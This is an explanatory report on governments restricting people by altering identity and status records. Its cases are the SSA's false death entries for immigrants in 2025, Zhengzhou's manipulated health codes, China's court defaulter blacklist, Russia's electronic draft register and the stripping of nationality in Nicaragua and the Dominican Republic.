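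Phone calls like these would quickly have detected the empty shops of July 2017. They would be much less likely to detect the targeting of one family, because a random sample would probably miss that family, and even if called, the family could say only that the machine had refused them. To find out whether someone had caused the refusal on purpose, an investigator would need to know who last changed the family's record, when, and what the family had done shortly before.

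## What happened when US officials recorded living immigrants as dead?

In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration (SSA) entered a date of death in the records of 6,231 living immigrants. We know a good deal about who changed the records and on whose instructions, because the agency has confirmed the change in writing and an executive who refused to make it has described the events to Congress.

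That executive, Jeremiah Schofield, worked at SSA for 25 years and retired in October 2025. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) has posted two accounts from him online. One is a declaration under penalty of perjury, dated 12 May 2026. The other is a longer, unsworn disclosure dated 3 June, which his representatives wrote with his help and which draws partly on anonymous SSA staff.

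### How a death date reaches the bank

Americans use their Social Security number to work, pay taxes and open bank accounts. The Social Security Administration's master record of these numbers, the Numident, lists each person's name, date and place of birth, parents' names and, after they die, date of death. The agency has issued more than 450 million numbers, according to a complaint quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

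When someone enters a date of death in the Numident, software automatically copies it to another database, the Death Master File. Banks, employers and government agencies use that file to check whether a person is alive. SSA is the issuer, and these organisations are relying services.

Schofield swore that when SSA records a living person as dead, their bank account and credit cards freeze immediately, their benefits stop and they cannot legally work. The unsworn disclosure also lists effects on health care, housing, utilities and driving licences. Both accounts describe what a death entry generally does, and it is not known how many of the 6,231 people lost an account or a job.

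Before SSA records a death, federal regulations require evidence such as a death certificate, a coroner's report or a statement from a funeral director or doctor. If someone has disappeared, SSA can presume death after seven years without contact. SSA still records some living people as dead by mistake, and staff call the correction "resurrection". The person has to take documents to a local Social Security office, which can take weeks because the offices are short of staff and see people only by appointment. In the first section's model, a death entry makes the daily loss very large, and the loss continues until office staff accept that the person is alive.

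### Bulk death dates for people over 115

SSA had begun adding death dates in bulk a few weeks earlier, for people who were almost certainly dead. The idea came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created in January 2025 to modernise federal software and improve efficiency. In February and March, Schofield met several times with three members of DOGE's SSA team, Antonio Gracias, Jon Koval and Payton Rehling. The three were associates of Elon Musk and told Schofield they were "volunteers".

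The team was looking for fraud and became interested in more than three million Numident records of people who would have been over 115 but had no date of death listed. Schofield told the team that the missing dates cost nothing because none of these people was receiving benefits, but the team still wanted them filled in. Schofield swore that he did not try to stop this, partly because he feared for his job and partly because the people were very unlikely to be alive.

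According to the disclosure, a working group arranged for the chief information officer's staff to add the dates overnight, hundreds of thousands at a time, after analysts screened out anyone who might be living. The group wanted to wait two to four weeks after a test run, in case living people came in to complain. Leland Dudek, the acting commissioner, told the group to start at once.

This project gave the chief information officer's staff a way to enter deaths in bulk without death certificates and without going through Schofield's office, which would have entered them by hand. That probably helps explain why the next request went through so quickly, though this is an inference.

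### How SSA recorded the first 6,231 people as dead

On the evening of 7 April 2025, Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, sent Dudek two memos. In the passages quoted in the disclosure, she asked SSA to "take all measures consistent with law" to stop convicted criminals and suspected terrorists who were in the country illegally from using Social Security numbers at banks, employers and state agencies.

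A Homeland Security official sent the names the next morning in an email that the Social Security Administration (2025) later released under the Freedom of Information Act. The official wrote that the people listed were on the terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records. They had been in the country on parole, a temporary permission to stay, which the government had ended that same day. The official asked Dudek to "take appropriate action".

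The email and the quoted parts of the memoranda show that Homeland Security asked SSA to act against the people on the list. They do not mention death records, so they do not show who first proposed recording these people as dead. Schofield understood that the proposal had also come from Homeland Security.

A day or two after the memoranda, Schofield was told to work out how to "kill off" the people on the list. He swore that he consulted the agency's policy office and its lawyers, who agreed that entering deaths without evidence would be illegal. His supervisor, Doris Diaz, thought so too and said she would tell her superiors. Schofield and his colleagues then began looking for a lawful way to give Homeland Security some of what it wanted.

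They soon discovered that someone in the chief information officer's office had already entered the deaths. The chief information officer was Scott Coulter, who had come to SSA as a member of the DOGE team and taken the post on 27 March. According to the unsworn disclosure, the only detailed account of what happened in that office, Coulter gave the list to a group of analysts, who expected to need at least a few days to check that each name matched its number. He called a meeting by phone, said that the White House was ringing him about the list, demanded the death dates that day, and said he would have a DOGE employee do the review instead.

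The analysts finished by the next morning. They flagged about 40 records with discrepancies, for instance where the name and birth date from Homeland Security did not match the Social Security number. An error like this could cause SSA to record a stranger who held that number as dead. As instructed, the analysts sent the 40 records to a DOGE member at Homeland Security. SSA staff do not know what happened to the records after that.

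Everyone on the list received the same date of death, 8 March 2025, a month before the government ended their parole. Schofield learned of the change when field offices reported living people whose numbers had stopped working. The entries were easy to recognise because thousands of people had supposedly died on one day, but a single false entry with a more plausible date would be much harder to spot.

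It is also doubtful that the list contained only criminals and suspected terrorists. In Axios's *Social Security is now an immigration enforcement tool* (2025), a White House official said that everyone on it was on the watch list or had an FBI criminal record. But the Washington Post, quoted in the disclosure, found a 13-year-old, a 14-year-old and two 16-year-olds on the list. SSA staff checked some of the youngest against their usual criminal history data and found nothing.

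SSA later explained the change to its inspector general, saying that Homeland Security had described these people as no longer lawfully present because their parole had ended. SSA also confirmed that it had acted at Dudek's direction. The exact figure of 6,231 comes from this explanation, which the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025) passed on in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden. Press reports give totals between 6,100 and 6,300.

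### From "dead" to "unverified"

By 18 April, nearly three dozen people had gone to field offices, proved they were alive and recovered their records, according to a Washington Post report listed in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead*. They were fewer than 1 percent of the people on the list. Some of the others may not have known yet that they had been recorded as dead, and some may have been afraid to go to a government office.

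In early June 2025 SSA removed the death entries for the whole group. Schofield does not know who ordered this. But on 23 June the agency began adding a "special indicator" to the same people's records. According to the inspector general's letter, the indicator marks a Social Security number that SSA may have assigned properly but whose holder has no current immigration status. Staff were to tell anyone in the group who got in touch that they could use a Homeland Security app to understand their options.

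Banks that check such a number now see "unverified". According to KFF Health News' *Social Security 'Resurrects' Immigrants From Death List; Benefits Still Blocked*, an unnamed administration official told the New York Times that this would achieve the same goal as the death entries by warning other organisations that the person might not be eligible for their services. *Sánchez, colleagues to Trump administration* (2025), from the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, quotes a letter in which ten members of Congress objected that the label could keep people from working, opening a bank account or receiving federal benefits, and could cause their citizen children to lose survivor benefits. The members also described the group as legally present, which contradicts what Homeland Security told SSA.

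SSA replaced a false statement about whether these people were alive with one about their eligibility. The new label is probably milder in one way. SSA distributes its death records to financial institutions, whereas a bank sees "unverified" only when it checks a number, so some existing accounts may have stayed open. But the new label is also harder to remove. People wrongly recorded as dead can disprove it by appearing in person with identification, but that doesn't prove immigration status, for which SSA relies on Homeland Security.

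### The list of 2.7 million

Schofield swore that in late April 2025, about two weeks after the first list, Homeland Security sent SSA a second one with 2.7 million names and asked it to mark them as dead too. He and a colleague checked 25 of the records and found that none of the people was dead. The vast majority were US citizens or lawful permanent residents, and as he recalls, only two needed further investigation to see whether they were in the country unlawfully.

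If the colleague drew the 25 people at random, as the disclosure says, the sample is large enough to indicate that most people on the list had no apparent status problem. The 95 percent interval for their share runs from about 74 to 99 percent, and even the low end would mean about two million people. Noem's memoranda concerned people without lawful status, which excludes citizens. The sample could not show how many people on the list were criminals or suspected terrorists, because SSA has no way to check that.

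The Washington Post reported that the list contained teenagers and elderly people, including a widow with permanent residence who was receiving survivor benefits, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Trump Planned to Add 2.7M Living People to Social Security Death File* (2026).

Schofield told Stephen Evangelista, who had succeeded Diaz, that he would not carry out the request and that Homeland Security should send a corrected list. He and the lawyers also discussed an alternative, a "special indicator" code that would require people to visit a field office without recording them as dead. This appears to be the kind of code SSA added to the first group's records in June. Schofield thought the code was much better than a death entry because SSA could reverse it, but he still objected that it would make the Numident less accurate.

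In the second half of May, SSA staff met by video with Koval, who had moved from SSA to Homeland Security. He agreed to take the list back and review it. He also wanted field offices to send the people who visited them to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations. Until then, SSA had sent people with immigration problems to the agency that handles immigration applications.

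After the meeting, Schofield told Evangelista he thought the real purpose was deportation. Evangelista disagreed. He asked the others in the room to stay quiet, called Koval on speakerphone and asked him why Homeland Security wanted these people marked as dead. By Schofield's sworn account, Koval said the department would welcome either of two outcomes: the people's lives would be ruined and they would "self-deport", or they would go to a Social Security office for help, be sent to immigration officials and end up in detention.

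If Koval did say this, the plan would have turned the repair procedure into a trap. A person who expects to be arrested at the counter may never go there, and would then stay cut off indefinitely. Any fallback that requires people to appear in person before the government that cut them off has this serious weakness.

Schofield heard the call himself and swore to his account of it. He says that Evangelista and another employee heard it too, so investigators can check his account with them. But he gave his declaration a year later, and Koval may remember the conversation differently. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Elizabeth Warren wrote to Koval on 4 June 2026 to ask for his version.

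The call was about the second list. Evidence of a similar aim for the first list comes mainly from the press. Weissert and Hussein (2025), in *Social Security is classifying more than 6,000 living immigrants as dead*, reported for the Associated Press that the purpose was to get the immigrants to leave. Noem's stated purpose, to stop people without lawful status from using Social Security numbers, would not by itself be coercive. But a status code would have served that purpose without falsely recording people as dead, and SSA adopted one ten weeks later. The April change was certainly a deliberate cutoff, and probably a coercive one.

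### What the government denies

In June 2026 an SSA spokesperson denied that the agency had put the 2.7 million names in the Death Master File, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald. A few days later a congressman asked Frank Bisignano, who had replaced Dudek as head of SSA, whether the agency was knowingly adding living people to the file. Bisignano said it was not, had not done so since he arrived, and had no plans to, according to FedScoop's *SSA hasn't marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (2026).

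According to 观察者网's *吹哨人：特朗普政府曾想“赐死”270万人，将移民赶出美国* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Post's article, a Homeland Security spokesperson did not answer the Post's questions about the plan but defended sharing information between agencies as essential for identifying who is in the country, including violent criminals. The summary also notes that a White House official had spoken in 2025 of adding another 92,000 people to the death records.

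These denials are compatible with Schofield's account. He says Homeland Security asked for the change and that, as far as he knew, SSA had not made it by the time he left in October 2025. In these denials, neither the spokesperson nor Bisignano addressed whether SSA received the request. Bisignano spoke only about his own time in office, so he did not contradict what SSA had already confirmed about April 2025.

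The size of the list, 2.7 million names, would not have been much of an obstacle. In October 2026, SSA announced that it had corrected nearly 50 million Social Security number records (Fox Business, *Social Security corrects nearly 50 million records in largest SSN cleanup*, 2026). There is no evidence that this cleanup was connected to the list.

### Why one refusal failed and the other may have worked

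Schofield's office refused both requests. SSA still recorded the immigrants in the first request as dead within days, but nobody is known to have carried out the plan in the second.

The first refusal failed because the people who refused did not control the database. They knew the rules and wrote the procedures for field offices, but the chief information officer's staff could change the records without them. Requiring approval from both offices would have made the refusal harder to bypass.

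The analysts under Coulter were in a weaker position. They could work slowly and flag problems, but he had already named someone who could do the job instead, as software might one day.

We can't conclude that the second refusal succeeded, because several other things had changed. Newspapers had reported on the first list, and people had begun to question whether SSA's actions were legal. The second list was more than 400 times as long and apparently full of citizens, who can vote and are harder to deport. SSA also had a new commissioner. With only two cases, there is no way to tell how much each of these mattered. The refusal seems to have at least caused a delay, because Schofield's sample gave SSA a concrete reason to send the list back, and Koval agreed to review it.

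Refusing was also risky. Diaz left the agency less than two weeks after agreeing that the first request was illegal, and Schofield believes she did not leave voluntarily. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists a Washington Post report that SSA had dismissed a senior executive who objected to the death entries. Schofield stayed until October but says he was excluded from further conversations about the second list.

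### What the March court order did and did not stop

A federal court had restricted DOGE's access to SSA records before the agency made the April change. Two labour unions and a retirees' organisation sued in February 2025, and Judge Ellen Hollander issued a temporary restraining order on 20 March. The table shows what the order covered.

| Action | Under the March 2025 order |
|---|---|
| A DOGE team member reads records that identify people | Forbidden, except for particular records, with training, background checks and a written explanation of the need |
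| A DOGE team member reads anonymised records | Allowed after training and background checks |
| An SSA employee carries out DOGE's agenda at the team's direction | Same limits as for the DOGE team |
| An SSA employee with no part in DOGE's work reads or changes records | Not covered |
| Homeland Security sends SSA a list of names | Not covered |

The day after the order, Hollander clarified that it exempted ordinary employees, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*. Dudek had apparently been considering closing SSA in response to the order, but said in *Statement from Acting Commissioner Dudek about Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) that because of the clarification, "I am not shutting down the agency." SSA needed the exemption to keep paying pensions, but the exemption also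 meant that the order did not stop the agency's own staff from falsifying a record.

Schofield swore that Gracias, Koval and Rehling left SSA immediately after the order. But Koval went on to handle the second list from Homeland Security, and Coulter became an SSA employee a week later, as chief information officer.

The litigation has not settled whether the April change broke the order. The disclosure argues that it did, because whoever entered the deaths needed records that identified people and was carrying out DOGE's agenda. But the request came from Homeland Security, and regular SSA employees were allowed to use such records.

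In its *Notice of Corrections to the Record* (2026), SSA acknowledged to the court that it had found other actions by its former DOGE team that potentially violated the order. Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026) reports that team members could still see data after the judge had suspended their access.

On 17 April 2025 Hollander replaced the temporary order with a preliminary injunction, which the Supreme Court suspended on 6 June 2025 (*Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees*, 2025). The suspension restored DOGE's access at about the time that SSA removed the false deaths, so the injunction is unlikely to be why SSA removed them. A footnote in the disclosure dates the suspension to 6 June 2026, but this must be a slip, because the disclosure itself is dated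 three days earlier.

In April 2026 a federal appeals court voted nine to six to vacate the injunction. According to Hollander's summary in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Order* (2026), the appeals judges agreed that the plaintiffs had standing to sue but found that they had not shown irreparable harm. The judges also called SSA's admissions "alarming" and left room for new evidence.

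Hollander then allowed the plaintiffs to demand documents and testimony. SSA objected in its *Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted* (2026) that it no longer had a DOGE team and that the lawsuit was about granting access to records, not misusing them. Hollander rejected the motion on 26 June (*Order*, 2026).

SSA has a point about the scope of the case, because the plaintiffs sued over who could look at the records, while the immigrants were harmed by false entries in them. The disclosure suggests that the immigrants could bring their own claims under the Privacy Act, a 1974 law that requires agencies to keep accurate records. However, people who sue under it have often struggled to prove that the agency acted wilfully.

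The inspector general's auditors are not investigating the April change either. In August 2025 the office told Wyden it planned no further evaluation. It was already reviewing wrongly recorded deaths, but only those from January 2020 to December 2024. The SSA Office of Inspector General's *Audit Finds Social Security Administration's Employees Did Not Always Document Reasons* (2026), which appears to be the result of that review, reports that staff sometimes removed false death entries without recording why. Such gaps would make it harder to tell deliberate false entries from accidental ones.

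## Where else have governments restricted people by changing an identity or status record?

The US death entries were false, and the immigrants mostly had to find out about them on their own. Officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou misused a COVID app in much the same way in 2022. China's courts and Russia's draft offices act more openly. They restrict people under published rules and are supposed to lift the restrictions once the person pays a debt or answers a summons. Nicaragua and the Dominican Republic have taken away people's nationality itself, and those people could do little to get it back.

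### Zhengzhou's red health codes

During the pandemic, people in China needed a health code on their phones to go almost anywhere. At the entrance to a shop or station, they scanned a venue code and could go in if the app showed green. Red was for people with COVID and their close contacts, who had to quarantine and could not enter public places or use public transport. Provinces and cities ran their own versions, so the same person could be green at home and red somewhere else.

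In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their money. Tens of billions of yuan were at stake, and in late May hundreds of people protested outside the banking regulator's office in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. When depositors arrived in the city in June, their codes in the COVID passport app turned red as they scanned in at the main railway station. Chang and Luo (2022) reported for Bloomberg in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* that official data showed no COVID risk areas in the city at the time. Two depositors told the reporters they ended up at a local school, where police told them to go home.

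A worker on the city's hotline blamed a database error. But on 22 June Zhengzhou's discipline inspectors, who investigate misconduct by officials, announced that officials had turned the codes red on purpose. They counted 1,317 affected depositors, 446 of them in the city. The other 871 were elsewhere. Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code* reports that they had scanned a Zhengzhou venue code that someone sent them. This suggests that the officials worked from a list of bank customers rather than just picking out protesters as they arrived. The list may have been longer than 1,317, since a depositor who never scanned a Zhengzhou code might have noticed nothing.

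China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that Feng Xianbin, who ran the social governance department of the city's epidemic control centre, and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, made the decision. Feng was also a senior member of the city's Communist Party commission for political and legal affairs, a type of body that supervises the police and courts. He was therefore responsible for keeping order and also had authority over a tool that could keep people off the streets. Two officials, Zhao Yong and Chen Chong, carried out the decision with Yang Yaohuan, a deputy manager at a city data company.

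Feng lost his Party and government posts. Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion, Chen a serious demerit, and Zhao and Yang ordinary demerits. These penalties were disciplinary, and a lawyer quoted in Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* said that any legal liability would depend on further investigation. The inspectors did not explain how the officials obtained the banks' customer details, without which the health system could not have distinguished depositors from other travellers.

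The red codes also affected some people who were not depositors. One depositor told Sixth Tone that the codes of four relatives on her household registration turned red along with hers on 14 June. All five turned green later that day, after heavy press coverage. Another depositor, in the coastal city of Qingdao, first saw a red code for Zhengzhou, which she had only planned to visit. A week later her Qingdao code turned red too.

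Red codes reappeared in early July, about two weeks after the punishments. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that nine depositors in several provinces said their codes had turned red although they had not left their cities. One person in Shenzhen said the authorities had taken him to a quarantine centre because of his code. One depositor said around 400 of them had planned to arrive in Zhengzhou that day. Many suspected that the codes were a warning. Zhengzhou's data bureau blamed "technical issues" during an overnight upgrade and said it had fixed them by 8 a.m.

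It is hard to tell who was right. Jia Mei, a homemaker in Shandong province, saw a red code at 6 a.m., rang the Zhengzhou hotline at 8 a.m. and saw the code turn green within minutes. Depositors took such quick changes as a sign that somebody was controlling the codes by hand, but the bureau said it had finished its repairs at 8 a.m. too. The upgrade may have reactivated the list from June. If so, the second round would have been an accident, but it could have happened only because the city had kept a list of bank customers in its health system.

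The June round was a coercive cutoff even though nobody sent the depositors a demand. Officials chose people by where they banked, not for any reason related to infection, and Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China’s Health Code System* (2022) reports that the purpose was to stop them from withdrawing their money. Public anger probably ended it so quickly because the misuse also threatened public support for COVID controls, which the national government cared about. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist Global Times, wrote that using health codes for other purposes would damage that support, and in July a commentary in the Party's People's Daily called for harsher punishments. A less sympathetic target might not have had such help. Chang and Luo mention an earlier report in which a human rights lawyer accused the authorities of tampering with his code to stop him travelling.

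### China's list of people who defy court judgments

China's national "social credit" system is a collection of records and blacklists that different agencies maintain. It does not give every citizen a single score, although many people outside China believe it does. Some cities have experimented with points, and private companies have run their own scores. In April 2026, China's economic planning agency and other departments issued a catalogue of 13 categories of credit information, including court judgments, and a list of 14 penalties, according to GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026).

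The best-known blacklist belongs to the Supreme People's Court, which launched it in 2013 for people and company representatives who refuse to obey court rulings. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) describes how the court publishes their names and partly hidden ID numbers, and arranges with transport companies and banks to stop those listed from buying plane tickets, high-speed rail tickets and luxury goods. Typically, the person listed has lost a lawsuit over a debt and not paid it, and they usually get off the list by paying.

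The court defends the list by arguing that a judgment means little if the loser can ignore it. The courts also handle too many cases to send an officer after every debtor. The Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), the draft of its annual report to the national legislature, counts 36.2 million cases that Chinese courts concluded in 2025. With a shared blacklist, ticket sellers and banks do part of the enforcement.

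The list has been shrinking, or at least growing more slowly. Courts added 2.457 million entries in 2024, 23.4 percent fewer than the year before, while 2.821 million were removed through "credit repair", according to court data carried by Webull, an investment platform. China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* reported that this was the first fall in a decade. In the first half of 2025 courts added 1.033 million entries, down only 2.46 percent from a year earlier. GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2025) also reports 5.312 million new enforcement cases in those six months, or roughly five for every new entry.

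The decline may partly show that the measures are working, as Shao Changmao, an enforcement official at the court, said, but the figures would also fall if courts became more selective, which they have been trying to do. GMT8 Press' *Strictly distinguish between dishonest and incapable persons subject to enforcement* describes the court's instruction to separate debtors who can pay and refuse from those who have nothing left. In the first section's model, the second group faces the full loss from refusing but has no way to comply, so listing them does harm without getting the creditor paid. The number of repairs doesn't show how many people left the list because they paid and how many left because a court decided that they couldn't.

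Determined debtors can get around the restrictions for a while. A man surnamed Gu in Jiangsu province bought plane and high-speed rail tickets despite the ban and took 25 trips abroad. After the court froze his bank account, he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to the payment app WeChat and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. He was eventually convicted. Courts held 4,461 people criminally responsible for defying rulings in 2025. That is a tiny share of the people on the list, and nearly all the others face no penalty beyond the restrictions.

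### Russia's call-up register

When Russia mobilised men for the war in Ukraine in 2022, many left the country or ignored the summons. The maximum penalty for not turning up was a fine of 3,000 rubles. Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense.’* (2026) describes how the government has since closed these gaps. In April 2023, it added an article on "Temporary Measures Aimed at Ensuring Appearance in Response to a Summons" to its main conscription law, the Russian Federation's *О воинской обязанности и военной службе* (1998). In October 2023, it raised the maximum fine to 30,000 rubles.

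The same reform set up an electronic register that draft offices fill automatically from state databases, according to Don State Technical University's *Информация об изменениях в системе воинского учёта*, a notice for students. The register even covers men who should have signed up for military records but never did. A second register lists the summonses. EUAA's *Delivery of conscription summonses*, a guide from the European Union's asylum agency, explains the sequence:

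1. The draft office enters a summons in the register. From that day, the man may not leave Russia.
2. Seven days later, the summons counts as delivered.
3. If he has not reported within 20 days of the date on the summons, he may no longer drive, take out a loan, register property or a vehicle, or register as a sole trader.

The travel ban ends only when the summoned man visits the draft office, according to The New Times, a Russian magazine. Since November 2025, the date on a summons must fall within 30 days of the summons entering the register, so an office can no longer prolong the ban by picking a distant date.

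Under the law, several agencies act on decisions recorded in the register. For example, the Russian Interior Ministry's *Об утверждении Порядка ограничения права на управление транспортными средствами* (2023) sets out how police limit a man's right to drive when the register contains a decision to restrict him.

For a long time, Russia mostly did not enforce the restrictions. The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Fully Launches Digital Call-Up System* (2025) reported a nationwide launch in May 2025, but in October Artem Klyga, a lawyer with the Movement of Conscientious Objectors, told EUAA that nobody was yet enforcing the bans on loans, driving and property. At the end of the year, he said most men with a summons could still leave the country. Meduza's *Russia’s conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025) quotes a reader living abroad who had been notified of the restrictions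 but had still been able to take out loans.

This changed in 2026. *Russia has shifted to a year-round conscription system* (Meduza, 2026) cites lawyers who said that border guards had begun stopping men at airports every week, and that in March more people complained of being unable to get a driving licence or complete a property sale. Get Lost, a group that helps men avoid military service, heard from 73 draft-age men who tried to leave between 18 and 31 August, of whom 50 got out. Because these men had contacted such a group, the figures don't measure how often border guards stop men in general, but they do show that enforcement was real and still patchy. One man crossed into Kazakhstan by land while the register showed a travel ban against him.

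Cases reported in The Moscow Times' *Призывники стали жаловаться на невозможность выехать из России* (2026) suggest that the databases do not update together. One man checked the register before his flight from Moscow to Yerevan and found no ban. An officer at passport control told him he could not leave, and the ban appeared in the register a few minutes later. A man from Novosibirsk learned of his summons only when border guards turned him back. The draft office then cancelled his restrictions, but the guards stopped him again two days later because their system still showed the ban. In the model's terms, repair is not complete until the slowest relying service has updated.

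Obeying a summons does not always prevent a ban, either. In November 2025 a 24-year-old reservist from the Rostov region reported to his draft office. The following September, border guards at Krasnodar airport handed him a notice that he could not leave Russia. The register had recorded him as "citizen did not appear". The Moscow Times' *В России начали ограничивать выезд запасников за границу по решению военкоматов* (2026) calls this the first known case of a draft office stopping a reservist at the border, and Get Lost warned against concluding from it that all reservists face bans. Such an error also works against the government, because men have less reason to report if reporting may not protect them.

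Meanwhile, people with no legal role in the system have begun to rely on it. In Moscow and the Samara region, some notaries have refused to certify powers of attorney for draft-age men unless the men show their entries in the summons register. According to Meduza's *Some Russian notaries won’t certify powers of attorney for draft-age men* (2026), rights groups say notaries have no authority to ask for this, and the national notaries' chamber told one mother it had issued no such instruction. The men wanted the documents so that someone else could deal with the draft office for them, and a refusal removes one of the few alternatives to going in person.

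The register may also give officials leverage by letting them exempt people from conscription. After hackers attacked the register's developer, the investigative outlet iStories reported that the software could quietly delete chosen men's records, cancel their summonses and hide them from conscription lists. It is not known whom this was meant to protect, but an official who can exempt people without leaving a trace could sell exemptions or offer them in return for loyalty.

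### What separates enforcement from abuse

Both the Chinese and the Russian measures are coercive by design. The aim appears in the title of Russia's law, and China's court openly uses exposure to make people comply. There is still a serious case that the measures are not wrong. Somebody who has won a lawsuit has a right to be paid, and a travel restriction is gentler than a debtors' prison. Several democracies, including Finland and South Korea, conscript young men and punish those who refuse. On Wertheimer's moral baseline, someone threatened with a fair penalty for breaking a genuine duty would not be left worse off than they ought to be.

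An important difference is who decides that a person owes something. In China, a judge rules against the debtor before the debtor is listed. In Russia, the draft office both issues the summons and triggers the ban, with no outside decision in between. The Chinese judge is a limited safeguard, however, because Chinese courts are not independent. In its own report, the Supreme People's Court commits itself to the Party's absolute leadership. A commercial creditor's claim may get a fair hearing, but a judgment against somebody the Party wants to silence would put that person on the same list.

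The timing also differs, because a Chinese debtor has already failed to obey a ruling, while a Russian man loses the right to leave on the day the summons enters the register, before he has had any chance to disobey it. Lawyers told Meduza that any notice triggers the ban, even one asking him to update his personal details. A government could defend this as a way to stop people fleeing, much as courts take some defendants' passports before trial, though those courts consider the defendant's case first.

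Paying a debt ends the matter, but a man who reports to a Russian draft office may come home with a call-up notice as well as his restored travel rights. The pressure can continue after he is in uniform. In March 2026, 101 conscripts asked the group Get Lost for help to desert, and its founder, Grigory Sverdlin, said that complaints of being coerced into signing army contracts had surged. Whether men have a duty to serve is also disputed, because many people inside and outside Russia consider the invasion of Ukraine a crime. In 2023 the Kremlin denied that the electronic system was meant to speed up mobilisation, according to Asia-Plus' *State Duma approves legislation on serving call-up papers online* (2023), while critics called it an "electronic Gulag".

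Finally, people must be able to challenge a wrong entry with someone outside the office that made it. Russians can appeal against the restrictions, for example if they had a good reason for not appearing, and rights groups have begun filing appeals through the government's online portal. As of April 2026, it was unclear whether these appeals worked. A newly announced law would also let the army send a man to his unit while his court appeal against a draft decision is pending, so a successful appeal may come too late to help him.

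By these standards, China's list is mostly enforcement when it is used for ordinary debts, but the same software could be used for abuse. Russia's register has more features of abuse, though its rules are public. Zhengzhou's red codes fail every test because no rule allowed them, no depositor had broken a health rule by banking in Henan, and the record was false.

### Taking away nationality

Nicaragua has punished critics by taking away their citizenship and the rights that come with it, which a blacklist leaves in place. In February 2023 the government put 222 political prisoners on a plane to Washington and stripped them of their nationality. Within a week, a court stripped 94 other critics of their nationality, including the novelists Sergio Ramírez and Gioconda Belli, and ordered the confiscation of their property. Another 135 prisoners lost their nationality after the government sent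 them to Guatemala in September 2024. The UN's Group of Human Rights Experts on Nicaragua has reported that the authorities also removed people's entries from the civil registry, stopped their pensions and seized their homes.

A government that cancels a passport still has a record that the person was born there. If it also deletes the birth record, the person may struggle to prove a marriage, a child's parentage or years of pension contributions, even to a foreign government that wants to help. Spain offered the exiles citizenship, which gave them a legal identity again but could not restore a house or a pension in Nicaragua.

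The people targeted also had no clear way to comply. Bishop Rolando Álvarez would have lost his nationality if he had boarded the plane to Washington. He refused, and the next day a court sentenced him to 26 years in prison and took away his nationality anyway. The government released him in January 2024, and he left for Rome. The measure mainly punished the people already expelled, but it also threatened critics still in the country, and the more than 300 cases in one month made that threat credible.

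In the Dominican Republic, the government took documents from people because of their ancestry. Officials claimed that for over 80 years they had mistakenly given Dominican papers to people born in the country to Haitian migrants, and they stopped these people from getting or renewing their ID. In 2013 the country's constitutional court ruled that people in this group were not Dominican, which left many of them stateless. Eve Hayes de Kalaf, who wrote a book on the subject, reports in The Conversation that tens of thousands of people ended up without documents and then without health care, welfare or education.

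The exclusion happened alongside a drive, backed by the World Bank, to give poor Dominicans proof of their legal identity. According to Hayes de Kalaf, international organisations "looked the other way" because they regarded who counted as a citizen as a matter for the state. More ID does not necessarily mean more inclusion. A campaign to register everybody also gives officials an occasion to examine everybody's papers, and as more services require the new ID, people who are refused it lose access to more of them.

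Here, too, the people affected could not have gained their documents by obeying, since nobody can change where their parents were born. The denial of documents was deliberate, but there is therefore less reason to call it coercive. A 2014 law, passed after an international outcry, was meant to restore nationality to people whose births had been recorded in the civil registry. Many of them have still struggled to get their papers, and people whose births were never registered had to apply as foreigners.

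### Was digital technology necessary?

Governments took away nationality long before computers. From 1933, Nazi Germany published the names of people it had stripped of citizenship in an official gazette. Nicaragua could have revoked citizenship, and Dominican clerks could have refused people birth certificates, without computers. Databases probably made both faster and harder to escape, because a change in a central registry reaches every office that checks it, whereas a clerk shown a paper certificate might not have seen the gazette. But the decisive steps were a court ruling, a law or an order to officials.

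China's blacklist depends more on technology. A court could post a debtor's name on a wall without a database, but it could not stop the debtor from buying a train ticket until ticket offices checked every passenger's ID against one.

In Russia, a clerk used to have to hand a draft summons to the man himself or to a relative willing to take it, so men avoided the draft by not answering the door. An electronic summons now counts as delivered without anyone finding him, and border guards can enforce the resulting travel ban the same day. Russia could have passed a law that treated posted letters as delivered, but it could hardly have notified every airport about each letter on the day it was sent.

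Zhengzhou is the clearest case of a cutoff that needed a digital system. The app let the organisers mark depositors who were still at home in other provinces and pass the cutoff off as a health measure. Police waiting at the station with a printed list might have caught a few hundred people, but they could not have done either of those things. The app also let five people organise the cutoff, while station staff and shop guards enforced it without knowing.

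| Case | Record changed | Who ordered it | What people lost | Did complying restore access? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhengzhou, 2022 | Health code | Two city officials | Free movement, chance to protest | No stated way to comply | Press coverage, then an inquiry; red codes briefly returned |
| China's defaulter list | Court blacklist | Courts | Plane and fast-train tickets, luxury purchases | Usually, by paying | Still in use |
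| Russia's call-up register | Summons and restriction entries | Draft offices, under a 2023 law | Foreign travel; later driving, loans, property deals | Supposed to, but not reliably | Still in use |
| Nicaragua, since 2023 | Nationality and civil registry | Government and courts | Nationality, pensions, property | No | No general reversal known; Spain offered citizenship |
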